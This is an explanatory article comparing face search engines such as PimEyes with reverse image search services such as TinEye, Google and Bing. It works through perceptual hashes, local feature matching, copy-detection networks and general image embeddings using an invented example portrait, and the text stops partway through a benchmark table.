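# How face search engines differ from reverse image search

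## Two questions a photo search can answer

A reverse image search takes a picture and returns copies of it or similar pictures. TinEye, run by the Canadian company Idée, and Google's image search are familiar examples. A face search engine takes a photo of a face and returns web pages with photos that appear to show the same person. PimEyes is probably the best-known one open to the public. The two kinds of search look much alike to the user, who uploads a photo, waits a few seconds and gets a grid of pictures with links.

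A search for copies answers the question "where else is this picture?", while a face search answers "where else is this person?" According to its help pages, TinEye finds exact and altered copies of an image but cannot find different images of the same people or objects. In *A Polish company is abolishing our anonymity*, Laufer and Meineck describe a Frankfurt banker, whom they call Dylan, who uploaded his current profile picture from a networking site to the face search engine PimEyes in 2020. PimEyes returned a snapshot from a party on a boat eight years earlier, when he had no beard. A search for copies could not have connected the two photos, because neither contains any part of the other.

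### One portrait and four other pictures

In an invented example, a woman called Ana has a studio portrait on her employer's website, and four other pictures are online. A blogger made the cropped copy by trimming the portrait to head and shoulders and saving it at lower quality. A friend took the later photo of Ana at a wedding, eight years after the portrait. For the face swap, someone put another woman's face into Ana's portrait but kept her hair, her blouse and the grey backdrop. The lookalike is an ordinary photo of an unrelated woman who resembles Ana.

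Ana's portrait is the query. The table sorts the four pictures by whether they derive from the portrait and whose face they show.

| | Ana's face | Another woman's face |
|---|---|---|
| **Same picture as the portrait** | Cropped copy: both kinds of search should return it | Face swap: a reverse image search should return it, a face search engine should not |
| **Different picture** | Later photo: a face search engine should return it, a search for copies should not | Lookalike: neither should return it as a match |

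Only the cropped copy produces a match in both kinds of search. People often test these services with a photo that is already online in several places, so both return the copies and seem to do the same job.

The face swap belongs in the top row because everything outside the face still comes from the portrait, and copy searches are meant to handle heavy editing. TinEye lets users sort results by "Most Changed", which puts the most heavily edited versions first, and has a comparison view that switches between the query and a match to show alterations. How well a copy search works on a swap must depend on how much of the frame the face fills, since a full-length portrait keeps most of the old picture and a tight headshot keeps little. The backdrop should make no difference to a face search engine, so a search for the other woman should find the swap and a search for Ana should not.

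Whether the lookalike is a wrong result depends largely on what the service claims to find. Some reverse image searches return similar pictures as well as copies, and the lookalike would simply be a similar picture there. Ana's later photo could also appear in such a list if she happened to stand in front of a grey wall in a similar blouse. A face search engine that returns the lookalike has made a mistake about who is in the photo. Users do run into such mistakes. In ABC 17 News' *Anyone can use this powerful facial-recognition tool*, a reporter searched for her own face on PimEyes and got work headshots, stills from old videos, a forgotten photo of herself dancing at a wedding in 2013, and many pornographic images of women who looked like her.

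Users often want a name, which neither kind of search supplies directly. The name comes from the page where the picture appears. In ITPro's *Visual search engine set for launch?*, an early report on TinEye, the company's chief executive, Leila Boujnane, described a user who had a photo of a soldier who had landed in Normandy and could not find out who he was. TinEye led to a tiny version of the photo on an American website that listed the men by name. PimEyes does not name anyone either, as Laufer and Meineck note, but the pages it links to often do. TinEye could lead to the soldier's name because someone had published the same photograph beside it. A face search needs only some photograph of the person beside the name, and for most people that is much more likely to be online.

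### From pixels to a list of results

A digital photo is a grid of pixels, small squares of one colour each, and a computer usually stores each colour as three numbers. If Ana's portrait is 1,200 pixels wide and 1,600 tall, it has 1.92 million pixels and 5.76 million numbers. Taken literally, the "pixel-by-pixel search" that ITPro said TinEye runs would compare two files number by number, and it would fail on the cropped copy. Cutting fifty columns from the left edge moves every remaining pixel fifty places, and saving the file at lower quality shifts many of the colours slightly. Hardly any of the numbers would still match, although anyone could see that the picture is the same.

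Both kinds of service therefore compare numerical summaries, much shorter sets of numbers or bits that software computes from the pixels. TinEye calls its summary a "fingerprint" and doesn't use the file's name or any other data attached to it. What a summary preserves determines which question the search can answer. A perceptual hash, a common summary for finding copies, changes little when someone slightly alters the picture. A face embedding, the summary used in face search, should change little when Ana ages or turns her head, but a great deal when the face is someone else's. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) uses "template", "feature vector" and "embedding" for the same thing.

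A face search also has to locate the face in the image, which a search for copies does not need to do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology*, the software usually detects a face, extracts its features into a mathematical representation, and compares the result with known faces. Ideally, the detection step excludes Ana's blouse and the studio backdrop. A search for copies can use both, so it may match the face swap, but it cannot match the later photo.

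Search services summarise pictures in advance and store the summaries in an index. Each search then compares the query image's summary with those in the index. TinEye builds its index by crawling the web, using software that follows links from page to page and processes the images it finds.

Each comparison produces a similarity score, a single number for how alike two summaries are. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the system reports a match, because two photos of one person rarely score a perfect match and two strangers rarely score zero. In a test report on police face recognition, the UK's National Physical Laboratory describes two settings that shape the list a user gets, the threshold and the number of top matches to return (NPL, 2025). A service with a low threshold and a long list will show many faces that merely look similar.

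Suppose a face search engine compares Ana's portrait with the four pictures and gives the cropped copy 98 out of 100, the later photo 74, the lookalike 66 and the face swap 30. With a threshold of 70, it correctly returns only the cropped copy and the later photo. At 60, it also returns the lookalike, which is a false match, a result that does not answer the question. At 80, it leaves out the later photo, which is a miss because the picture is in the index and shows Ana. The US standards agency NIST defines the same two errors for face recognition in *Annex 16*, as the incorrect association of two subjects and the failed association of one. Misses happen when two images of one person get a low score, and the National Academies list changes in appearance and loss of detail among the causes. Eight years and a dim wedding hall could easily cause both in the later photo.

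A miss is different from a gap in the index. If the friend never put the wedding photo online, or put it on a site the service does not crawl, the search will not find it at any threshold. TinEye does not index social media sites such as Facebook or LinkedIn, and warns that a picture with no results may still exist elsewhere online.

Whether a result is an error also depends on the question. The face swap is a correct result in a search for copies of Ana's portrait but a false match in a search for Ana herself. TinEye is right to leave out the later photo, which isn't a copy of the portrait, but PimEyes makes an error if it has that photo in its index and leaves it out of a search for Ana. Very little can therefore be inferred about the accuracy of one kind of search from the accuracy of the other.

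### From TinEye to PimEyes

TinEye opened in May 2008. While it was still in beta, ITPro reported that its index held "several hundred million" images and that Idée aimed the service at photographers and picture companies, who wanted to know where their work was appearing. They could not find out with a text search, which could find a picture only if the right words appeared near it.

Google brought picture queries to a much larger public. It had offered them on phones since 2009 through its Goggles app, and in June 2011 it added Search by Image to its ordinary image search. Google's *Search by text, voice, or image* (2011) explains that the software finds an image's most distinctive points, lines and textures, makes a mathematical model from them and matches the model against billions of images. Google expected the search to work best for pictures that already had related content online,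 such as landmarks and paintings, and less well for a toddler's finger painting.

Google's Search by Image did not recognise faces. In the week it launched, Matt McGee tested it with a portrait of himself for Search Engine Land's *Up Close With Google's Search By Image*. Google found web pages with the same image, including some versions cropped down the middle. Its "visually similar images" had a comparable mix of shapes, proportions and colours, and included a stuffed monkey. TinEye returned several exact matches for the same portrait and led to McGee's name. Because the test used only one face, it shows the kind of result each service produces but not how often either succeeds.

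Google could have gone further, since its photo service Picasa already recognised faces, as Search Engine Land pointed out. But face recognition had become a sensitive privacy issue, and the company stressed that Search by Image did not use it. Nine years later, Laufer and Meineck gave much the same explanation for why PimEyes found so much more than Google's image search. They wrote that the technology would be no problem for Google, but privacy law would. If they are right, face matching stayed out of the big search engines mostly because of restraint and regulation.

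Smaller companies filled the gap. In 2016 the Russian firm NtechLab launched FindFace, which for a time let users search for people on the social network VK by photo. Two computer programmers in Poland founded PimEyes, which searches the open web, in 2017 (Michigan Public, 2023). The two, Łukasz Kowalczyk and Denis Tatina, started it as a hobby project. By summer 2020 anyone could use it for free without registering. Clearview AI, the better-known company whose face index also comes from the web, reserved its tool for the authorities.

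The New York Times' *A face search engine anyone can use is alarmingly accurate* (2022) gives the clearest early picture of what PimEyes could do for an ordinary subscriber. The newspaper searched for a dozen of its own journalists, with their consent, and PimEyes found photos of every one. The results included a photo of one reporter dancing at a museum event a decade earlier, and a stranger's picture from a Greek airport with a foreign correspondent in the blurry background. Most matches were correct, but the wrong ones for women often came from pornography sites.

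By the time of the paper's test, PimEyes had a new owner, Giorgi Gobronidze, a Georgian academic who had set up a company in December 2021 to acquire it. The service has changed little since 2020. Köver (2026), in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt*, found it still online in October 2026, at 32.90 euros a month in Germany for up to 75 searches a day. By then, an EU ban had applied for more than a year and a half to AI systems that build face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of the web. The German regulator has not yet publicly decided whether the ban covers PimEyes.

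### Why people confuse the two

Some of the confusion comes from the companies themselves. PimEyes' home page, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, has the heading "Face Search And Reverse Image Search Engine", and further down the company invites visitors to "perform a reverse image search" to find pictures containing a given face. PimEyes defines reverse image search to include finding similar things, similar people, and larger or smaller versions of one image, and gives Google Images as the best-known example. A rival's page, FaceCheck.ID's *Reverse Image Search*, also has both labels in its title. The wording has an obvious commercial use, since many more people have heard of reverse image search than of face search, though neither company gives that as its reason.

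PimEyes also offers its "reverse image search technology" to creators who want to catch unauthorised use of their photography or digital designs. This calls for a search for copies, because face matching cannot work on images without faces, such as a logo or a landscape.

The news outlet Michigan Public used similar shorthand when it called PimEyes "like a reverse image search on steroids". The phrase conveys how startling the results can be, but it suggests that PimEyes is a stronger version of the same tool. A more powerful TinEye would find smaller fragments and more heavily edited copies of Ana's portrait, but it still wouldn't return the wedding photo. A better PimEyes would find more wedding photos and be less likely to return the face swap, which may be the picture Ana most needs to know about.

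## How image fingerprints find copies of a picture

The blogger's cropped copy of Ana's portrait is a near-duplicate, a copy that someone has changed by resizing, compression, cropping or light editing. To find it, a search engine needs a fingerprint that stays almost the same after such changes. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology*, an overview from the UK communications regulator, describes hashing as an umbrella term for ways to fingerprint files. Many common hashes can't match the cropped copy to the original, because any change to a file alters its hash completely.

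SHA-256, for example, is a cryptographic hash. It turns a file of any size into 256 bits and is designed so that the smallest change to the file scrambles them. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba (in hexadecimal, where each character represents four bits), while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If the blogger changed one pixel of the portrait by one shade, about 128 of the 256 bits would flip, as many as would differ between two unrelated files. A cryptographic hash can confirm that two files are identical, but it can't show that a resaved copy of the portrait is more similar to the original than an unrelated photo is.

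Slightly altering a picture changes only a few bits of its perceptual hash. Software compares two hashes by their Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ. A small distance means high similarity, so two pictures count as a match if the distance is no greater than a set threshold.

### A picture in 64 bits

The difference hash, or dHash, is one of the simplest perceptual hashes. Documentation on Mintlify credits it to Neal Krawetz, who described it in "Kind of Like That". According to code comments in *imgfprint 0.4.0*, an open-source fingerprinting library on docs.rs, the software shrinks the picture to a grey grid nine pixels wide and eight tall, then compares each pixel with its right-hand neighbour. The nine pixels in each row give eight comparisons, so the eight rows give 64 bits.

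The table shows three of the eight rows for Ana's portrait, with invented values from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Each bit is 1 if a pixel is lighter than the one to its left, and 0 otherwise. The third column shows the same rows after someone lightens the whole picture by 30 shades.

| Row | Portrait | Lightened copy | Bits for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, backdrop | 168 165 161 158 154 149 147 142 139 | 198 195 191 188 184 179 177 172 169 | 00000000 |
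| 4, face | 166 163 88 190 204 176 121 74 140 | 196 193 118 220 234 206 151 104 170 | 00110001 |
| 8, blouse | 161 118 97 103 92 71 66 58 131 | 191 148 127 133 122 101 96 88 161 | 00100001 |

Adding 30 to every pixel changes all the grey values but none of the bits, because the lighter of two neighbours stays lighter. A much stronger change can flip a bit. If the blogger lightened the portrait by 70 shades, the pixels with values 190 and 204 in row 4 would both reach the maximum of 255. The bit that records the rise between them would flip, and the Hamming distance over these three rows would be 1.

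Shrinking the picture also gives the hash much of its stability. The portrait is 1,200 by 1,600 pixels, so each pixel of the small grid averages more than 26,000 original ones. Compression errors in those pixels mostly cancel out. Cutting fifty columns of pixels from the left edge ruins a pixel-by-pixel comparison, but it shifts the shrunken picture by at most three-eighths of a grid column.

A little retouching could flip several of the bits that come from the backdrop, because neighbouring pixels there differ by only two to five shades. Each of those bits counts as much as one from the sharp edge between hair and cheek. This weakness matters less in a collection where the duplicates are nearly identical. The travel site Jetsetter used dHash to filter duplicates out of hundreds of thousands of photos, according to *Duplicate image detection with perceptual hashing in Python*.

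### Wave patterns: pHash and PDQ

Two other well-known hashes, pHash and Meta's PDQ, record broad patterns of light and dark instead of differences between neighbouring pixels. Both use the discrete cosine transform, which measures how strongly a picture contains each of a set of wave patterns. These range from a wave that changes once from light to dark across the whole frame to one that alternates from one pixel to the next.

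Suppose a row of four pixels has grey values of 160, 150, 110 and 100. To measure the slowest wave, the software multiplies them by 0.924, 0.383, −0.383 and −0.924, which are points along half a cosine wave, and adds the results to get about 71. For the fastest wave, the multipliers are 0.383, −0.924, 0.924 and −0.383, and the total is about −14. Adding 30 to every pixel changes neither total, because each set of multipliers sums to zero. If compression instead adds 3 to the first and third pixels and subtracts 3 from the others, the slow total changes by about 3 and the fast one by about 8. Fine damage like this mainly affects the fast waves, so pHash and PDQ discard those and keep the slow ones.

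For a whole picture, the software runs the calculation across the rows and down the columns. The usual version of pHash keeps 64 slow patterns and writes a 1 for each one whose total is above the median. PDQ starts from a 64 by 64 grid and keeps 256 patterns, so its hash has 256 bits. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) says that PDQ draws heavily on pHash, although the company's engineers built PDQ separately. Companies can compare hashes without having the original pictures, so they can share lists of hashes without sharing the pictures.

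Cutting at the median makes about half the bits 1s, so two random strings of this kind should differ in about 128 of 256 bits. Meta's instructions for PDQ recommend treating two pictures as a match if they differ in 31 bits or fewer, according to pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), a third-party version of the software. The chance of two truly random strings being that close is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion.

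PDQ fingerprints of different photos differ by close to the amount expected of random strings. *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2023) compared about 50 million pairs of different photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The average PDQ distance was 128 bits, with a standard deviation of about 8. The closest pair differed in only 10 bits, but it may well have been two versions of one photo, because the researchers had removed only exact duplicate files.

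They also made seven altered versions of each of 250,000 photos and measured how much the hash changed. The table shows their averages, converted into bits.

| Change to the photo | PDQ distance (of 256) | pHash distance (of 64) |
|---|---|---|
| Saved as a JPEG at quality 30 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Enlarged by half | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| Shrunk to a 96-pixel thumbnail | 18.5 | 1.6 |
| Watermark in one corner | 26.3 | 7.9 |
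| 5% trimmed from every side | 83.3 | 10.8 |
| 30-pixel black border added | 101.1 | 17.0 |
| Mirrored | 127.4 | 31.4 |
| *Unrelated photo, for comparison* | 128.0 | 31.4 |

Compression and resizing barely change the fingerprint, but trimming a twentieth from each side puts the average photo far over PDQ's limit of 31 changed bits. This is probably because PDQ's patterns are so fine. Trimming a picture and scaling it back to size moves details near the edge by about 5% of the picture's width. PDQ's finest waves go from light to dark in about 6%, so the shift almost swaps their light and dark areas. The patterns in pHash are up to twice as broad, and the same trim changes 17% of its bits, compared with 33% for PDQ.

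Mirroring is even worse. Half of the side-to-side waves look the same in a mirror, and the other half swap light for dark. This flips about half the bits, so the mirrored copy is as far from the original as an unrelated photo.

### What is public about PhotoDNA and TinEye

Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid began developing PhotoDNA in 2009 to recognise known images of child sexual abuse. They have never published the full design. In its early descriptions, Microsoft said the software converted a picture to black and white, divided it into squares and measured the shading in each one. McKeown and Buchanan report that PhotoDNA appears to use edges, which would be consistent with measuring how the shading changes within each square.

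Independent error rates for PhotoDNA are hard to find because Microsoft controls who may use it. McKeown and Buchanan left it out of their tests. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026), which benchmarks 21 ways to fingerprint an image, also leaves it out, because the licence allows only child-safety work.

Idée, which owns TinEye, said in September 2025 that TinEye's index held 77.6 billion images. The company describes what TinEye's fingerprint can do but not how the software computes it. TinEye is supposed to find cropped and heavily edited copies, many of which a single hash of the whole frame, such as PDQ, would miss. It therefore probably uses a stronger method, perhaps matching local details, but Idée has not confirmed this.

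### Matching local details

Hypha's *Similarity at scale* reproduces a diagram from Facebook's technical document on PDQ. The diagram arranges matching methods by how deeply they analyse a picture. PhotoDNA, PDQ, pHash and dHash are near the shallow end, where methods need little computation. SIFT, the best-known method for matching local details, is further along.

SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) finds points that stand out from their surroundings, such as the corner of a collar or the glint on an earring. It describes the small patch around each point by the directions in which the patch gets lighter, measured relative to the patch's own size and orientation, so the description changes little if someone enlarges or rotates the picture. To compare two pictures, the software pairs each point in one with the most similar point in the other.

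Some pairs will be wrong, since one patch of hair looks much like another, so a second step checks the geometry. Suppose the blogger cut 300 pixels from the left of Ana's portrait and 200 from the top. An earring that was 480 pixels across and 620 down is now 180 across and 420 down. A button at 610 and 1,050 is now at 310 and 850. Every detail still in the picture has moved by the same amount. An algorithm called RANSAC picks a few pairs at random, works out the shift, turn and change of size that would explain them, and counts how many other pairs fit. After many tries, it keeps the combination that fits the most pairs.

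Dozens of details are very unlikely to line up under the same shift by chance, so a fragment of the portrait can be enough to identify it. If Ana wore the same earrings at the wedding, one or two points might match, but the rest would not line up. Google's 2011 account of Search by Image mentions distinctive points, lines and textures, so it seems to describe a method of this kind.

Local matching needs details, and a picture of a plain wall has few. It is also too slow to run against every picture in a large index. Copy-detection systems therefore usually work in two stages: a compact fingerprint produces a shortlist, and local matching often checks the candidates on it (Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2022, *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*).

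### Networks trained to recognise copies

A neural network can produce the fingerprint for that shortlist. Pizzi and colleagues at Meta AI built a network called SSCD purely to find copies. They count two images as copies only if both come from the same two-dimensional source, so two shots from the same studio session are not copies, however alike they look.

Training uses batches of 4,096 pictures, and nobody has to label what they show. The software makes two altered versions of each picture by cropping, mirroring, blurring or recolouring it at random. It also compresses some versions or adds text or emoji to them, and a few contain part of another picture. The network turns every version into an embedding of 512 numbers. Training adjusts the network so that two versions of the same picture have a higher cosine similarity to each other than to versions of other pictures in the batch. The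 alterations used in training determine which changes the finished network will tolerate.

Pizzi and colleagues also added a penalty for embeddings of different pictures that lie close together. This spreads the embeddings out, and it made a large difference. A copy detector should keep the embeddings of two photos of similar lawns far apart, whereas a network that sorts pictures by subject should put them close together.

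The researchers tested SSCD on DISC2021, a dataset Facebook's researchers built for the Image Similarity Challenge. It has a million reference images and 50,000 queries, 10,000 of which are copies of reference images. They measured performance by micro average precision, which ranks the proposed matches for all queries in a single list and is higher when true copies rank above false matches. SimCLR, the general-purpose training method on which SSCD builds, scored 13.1 out of 100, and SSCD scored 61.5. Adding the spreading penalty alone raised an intermediate version's score from 33.0 to 50.4. SSCD's score rose to 72.5 when the researchers lowered the match scores of queries that resembled many unrelated background pictures.

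SSCD probably performs better on the contest images than it would on other pictures. Kazempourradi and colleagues point out that the DISC2021 queries were made with the same kind of artificial alterations used to train the network. In their test on a subset of those images, SSCD scored 79.5, while DINOv2-S, a general-purpose image embedding, scored 44.4. On product photos the scores were closer, at 76.3 for SSCD and 70.3 for DINOv2-S.

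### A benchmark of hashes and networks

That product-photo test is the most useful comparison for ordinary copy searches because it tests hashes and networks on the same edits at the same strictness. Kazempourradi and colleagues built an index of 98,985 pictures from Amazon listings. They altered 2,000 of the pictures in 35 ways, from mild compression to pasting the picture onto another photo, and searched for the originals. They made the same changes to pictures outside the index to measure false matches.

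In the last column of the table, a search counts as successful only if the original ranked first and also passed a strict threshold. The threshold allowed one false match in ten million comparisons, which for this index means about one false match per hundred searches for a picture it doesn't contain.

| Method | Type | Original ranked first | Original first and above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
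| dHash | 64-bit hash | 56.0% | 0.0% |
| pHash | 64-bit hash | 56.3% | 37.3% |
| PDQ | 256-bit hash | 57.9% | 49.5% |
| DINOHash | 96-bit hash from a network | 76.9% | 23.7% |
| DINOv2-B | general-purpose embedding | 87.2% | 65.0% |
| SSCD | copy-detection embedding | 92.9% | 71.2% |
| Winner of the 2021 contest's descriptor track | copy-detection embedding | 91.9% | 75.5% |

dHash scored zero even though it put the right picture first in more than half of the searches. Too many different product photos have nearly the same 64 bits for any limit on distance to be strict enough. At a looser setting, which allowed false matches in 1% of searches for absent pictures, dHash found 31.3%.

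*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025), which introduced DINOHash, estimates false matches by assuming that the bits of unrelated pictures behave like independent coin tosses. Product photos probably fit that assumption less well, because they share centred objects and white backgrounds.

Hashes and networks differ mostly in how well they handle changes of geometry. Every method handled compression, resizing and colour changes almost perfectly. When the researchers kept only the central 70% of each side, about half the area, PDQ ranked the original first in 0% of searches and SSCD in 98%. Rotating the picture by 15 degrees also reduced PDQ to 0%. Mirroring is simple to handle by searching with all eight mirrored and quarter-turned versions of the query, which raised PDQ's overall success from 49.5% to 54.6%.

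The overall percentages depend on the researchers' mix of edits, which included many severe ones. A photographer whose pictures mostly get shrunk and recompressed would do much better than 49.5% with PDQ, and someone looking for screenshots would do worse with any of the methods.

### Misses and false matches

A large crop defeats a whole-frame hash because the small grid now covers a different part of the scene. *Dataset Collections* (2026) reports the same weakness in a search for repeated scans in collections of 3D medical images, in which people inspected 5,000 candidate pairs by hand. Of the pairs within the chosen Hamming distance, 99% were true duplicates, but so were about a quarter of the sampled pairs beyond it. Many of those missed duplicates were scans that had been cropped or had their brightness range cut.

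Collages and screenshots are harder to match than crops because most of the frame shows something else. When Kazempourradi and colleagues pasted pictures at half size onto another photo, the best network ranked the original first in 58% of searches. For pictures inside a screenshot, the best result was 18%. No hash found any of the originals in either test. Pizzi and colleagues suggest local matching for such partial copies, because a single embedding has to describe the entire frame.

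False matches tend to come from pictures with little in them. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image collection, shows groups of unrelated pictures whose pHashes differ by a single bit. One group has a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each small against a plain background. The hash's 64 bits describe the broad layout, which is nearly the same in each picture. The MONET team ran SSCD as a second pass to correct these errors and to catch mirrored, heavily cropped and watermarked copies that pHash misses. PDQ includes a quality score for this problem, and the advice quoted on pkg.go.dev is to discard hashes that score 49 or less out of 100.

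Templates cause trouble even for strong methods. Amazon sellers put the same artwork on cases for different phones, which produces nearly identical pictures that aren't the same photo. Kazempourradi and colleagues removed these variants before their main test. When they included the variants and counted them as errors, they had to tighten the thresholds so much that no method found more than about 24% of the originals, even at the 1% setting.

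Checking local details did not solve the problem. The researchers used SIFT and RANSAC to check the top result of a DINOv2 search, requiring at least 12 points to agree. Across 26,820 searches, false matches fell from 180 to 104, and the success rate fell from 61.2% to 60.4%. To remove every false match from the pictures used to set thresholds, they had to require 278 agreeing points, which lowered the success rate to 20.6%. The threshold had to be this high because two phone cases with the same artwork share hundreds of details in the same arrangement.

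Pizzi and colleagues also warn that SSCD may treat separate photos of the same landmark as copies, since thousands of tourists photograph it from nearly the same spot.

These success rates were measured only on pictures that the researchers had put in the index. A web index lacks some pictures, so the chance of finding a given copy is even lower.

### Ana's portrait as the query

The cropped copy keeps only Ana's head and shoulders, about a third of the original area. PDQ would almost certainly miss it, because even much lighter trimming disrupts the hash. A copy-detection network has a good chance of finding it, and local matching has a better one, because the earring, collar and hairline are still in the same arrangement.

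The search may well return the face swap as a copy. If the face is an oval of about 400 by 550 pixels, it covers only 9% of the portrait, and the rest is Ana's original. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran 6,000 searches with pictures that had been partly replaced or altered, and SSCD still ranked the original first in 97.9% of them. The size of the edit mattered much more when they required a minimum similarity score. At the looser of their thresholds, 99% of pictures passed when the edit covered 1% of the picture, but only 33% passed when it covered a quarter. A swap in a tight headshot could therefore drop out of the results even though the original is the closest picture in the index.

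Once a search returns the face swap, software can line it up with the original and mark the region that changed. In the same benchmark, SIFT lined up 95.6% of edited pictures with their originals.

The lookalike shouldn't appear in the results unless her photo shares the portrait's layout. Ana's colleagues are a more likely source of false matches. If a photographer took everyone's portrait with the same backdrop, lighting and pose, a short hash could place a colleague's portrait much closer to Ana's portrait than Ana's own wedding photo is.

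A copy search misses the wedding photo by design. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran a comparable test with 1,000 new photos of products already pictured in the index, and counted any match to the earlier photo as an error. SSCD had the highest error rate of any method, at only 0.7%. The wedding photo differs more from the earlier picture than those product photos did, because the person is eight years older and in a dim hall.

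## How general visual search finds pictures that look alike

Google Lens, Bing Visual Search and Yandex Images look for copies of a picture, but they also return pictures that only resemble it. *Web-Scale Responsive Visual Search at Bing* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes how Bing represents each picture by several embeddings. The common explanation that these engines compare pixels while PimEyes compares embeddings is therefore wrong, at least for Bing. Google and Yandex very probably do something similar to Bing, though they have published less about it.

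The real difference is what each network learned to treat as alike. The table shows how this might affect a search for Ana's portrait.

| Training material | What gets similar embeddings | Likely to be close to Ana's portrait |
|---|---|---|
| Altered versions of one picture, with different pictures pushed apart (SSCD) | Copies | The cropped copy |
| Pictures with their captions (CLIP) | Pictures that the same words would describe | Other women's business portraits |
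| Crops and altered views of one picture (DINO) | Pictures with similar objects, textures and layout | Studio portraits with similar clothes and backdrops |
| People's judgements of similarity (one of Bing's networks) | Pictures that people find similar | Much the same studio portraits |
| Many photos of each person (face recognition) | Photos of one person | The wedding photo |

### Training on people's judgements

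For one of Bing's networks, Hu and colleagues showed people a query picture and two others, and asked which of the two was more similar to the query. They then trained the network to put the chosen picture closer to the query than the rejected one, by at least a set margin. The penalty for each set of three pictures is the squared distance from the query to the chosen picture, minus the squared distance to the rejected one, plus the margin, or zero if the result is negative.

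Suppose the query is Ana's portrait, and the other two pictures are a stranger's studio portrait with a similar blouse and Ana's own wedding photo. Most people would probably choose the stranger's portrait. If its squared distance from the query is 0.9, the wedding photo's is 0.6 and the margin is 0.2, the penalty is 0.9 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.5. To reduce it, training moves the stranger's portrait closer to Ana's and the wedding photo further away, which is the opposite of what a face recognition network needs.

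Bing combines this embedding with many other features. It first uses a crude summary to narrow tens of billions of pictures to several million, then a single compressed embedding to narrow those to thousands. It ranks the remainder using all the embeddings, colours, product categories, text from the pages where the pictures appear, and "face recognition features". Hu and colleagues do not explain how much the face features affect the results.

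### Training on captions and altered views

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is probably the best-known general-purpose image network. It was trained on 400 million pictures with accompanying text, according to *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026). One network turns each picture into an embedding, and another does the same for each text. Training raises the similarity between a picture and its own text relative to the other texts in the batch.

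Suppose a batch has three captions, and Ana's portrait has a cosine similarity of 0.30 to its own caption, 0.10 to one about a lighthouse and 0.05 to one about a plate of pasta. The software multiplies each similarity by a scale factor, say 10, and raises the number *e* to each result, which gives 20.1, 2.7 and 1.6. The correct caption's share of the total is 82%, and training pushes it towards 100%.

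Anything that the picture and its caption have in common can raise the share. If the caption is "smiling businesswoman in a white blouse", representing the smile, the blouse and the look of a business portrait helps the network match the picture to the caption. Representing the distance between Ana's eyes doesn't help, because the same caption would fit thousands of other women.

DINO, a method from Meta's researchers, needs no captions. *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025) describes its second version, DINOv2, as a pair of networks called the student and the teacher. The teacher receives a large part of a picture, the student receives a heavily altered view of it, and the student is trained to match the teacher's output. One view of Ana's portrait may contain mostly her face and another mostly her blouse. Since both should produce similar outputs, the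 embedding is likely to represent her clothes and setting as well as her face.

Neither method gives the network any indication that the studio portrait and the wedding photo show the same woman. A caption with her name could, but a private person's name appears in very few captions.

### Similar hair, blouses and backdrops

*Mixed-Modality Dual Face-Hair Retrieval* (2026) plots CLIP's embeddings for photos of 30 people. When each person had the same hairstyle in every photo, each person's photos formed a tidy cluster. When the hairstyles varied, photos of the same person drifted apart, and clusters for different people with similar hair sometimes merged. The plot reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, so it can't show how often a search would make such mistakes, but they could affect a search for Ana, whose hair may have changed over eight years.

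Google's results show the same kind of confusion. Language Log's *Image search results* (2020) describes a search in which Google labelled a man's portrait "gentleman" and returned portraits of other men as "visually similar images". A commenter pointed out that the portraits were all monochrome, that most of the men had dark hair, and that the match "failed a bit on the moustache".

A search with Ana's portrait may therefore return a page of women in pale blouses against grey backdrops. The lookalike might be among them, but she would be no more likely to rank highly than a woman with a quite different face whose portrait was taken by Ana's photographer. The wedding photo would probably rank far below both.

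### How a general search can name a celebrity

A general search engine can often name a famous person without comparing faces, because a copy of the picture can lead to a page with the name, as it did for the TinEye user with the Normandy soldier. Yandex estimates that an image on the web has three duplicates on average, and a publicity photo of an actor must have far more. Bing uses page text in its ranking, so when it finds the copies, it also has many captions.

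The network itself may also link faces to names. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (2022) found that CLIP memorises the appearance and names of individuals, but its experiments used only celebrities and other public figures. Their faces appear next to their names often enough for CLIP to learn the connection from captioned images.

Microsoft also once built a feature for this purpose. According to eWeek, Bing's People Recognition drew boxes around the faces of public figures in image results, and clicking a box showed information about the person.

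It is hard to tell from a single search whether a name came from a caption, a list of known faces or both. *A Brief Comparison of Reverse Image Searching Platforms*, published by the security company DomainTools in August 2024, tested a still of the actor Fisher Stevens in the film *Hackers*. Bing named Stevens, Google suggested "villain hackers", and Yandex returned mostly identical stills, along with other pictures of the character. Copies of the still were online, so Bing could have used either source or both. An unpublished photo of Stevens would have been a better test of face recognition.

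### General networks on face recognition tests

In *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) compared general networks with two dedicated face recognition networks, AdaFace and ArcFace. One test used Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of 13,233 news photos of 5,749 people. They compared every possible pair of photos and set each network's threshold to give a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01%, which means that one in 10,000 pairs showing different people was wrongly scored as a match.

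The table shows the true match rate, which is the share of same-person pairs that reached the threshold. OpenCLIP is an open-source version of CLIP, and BLIP-2 is another network trained on pictures and text. The crops range from little more than the face to the full picture with its background.

| Network | Tight crop | Looser crop | Full picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63.5% | 69.0% | 70.7% |
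| OpenCLIP | 65.0% | 76.8% | 81.7% |
| BLIP-2 | 78.9% | 82.0% | 41.9% |
| ArcFace | 98.9% | 99.1% | 32.9% |
| AdaFace | 99.1% | 99.3% | 77.3% |

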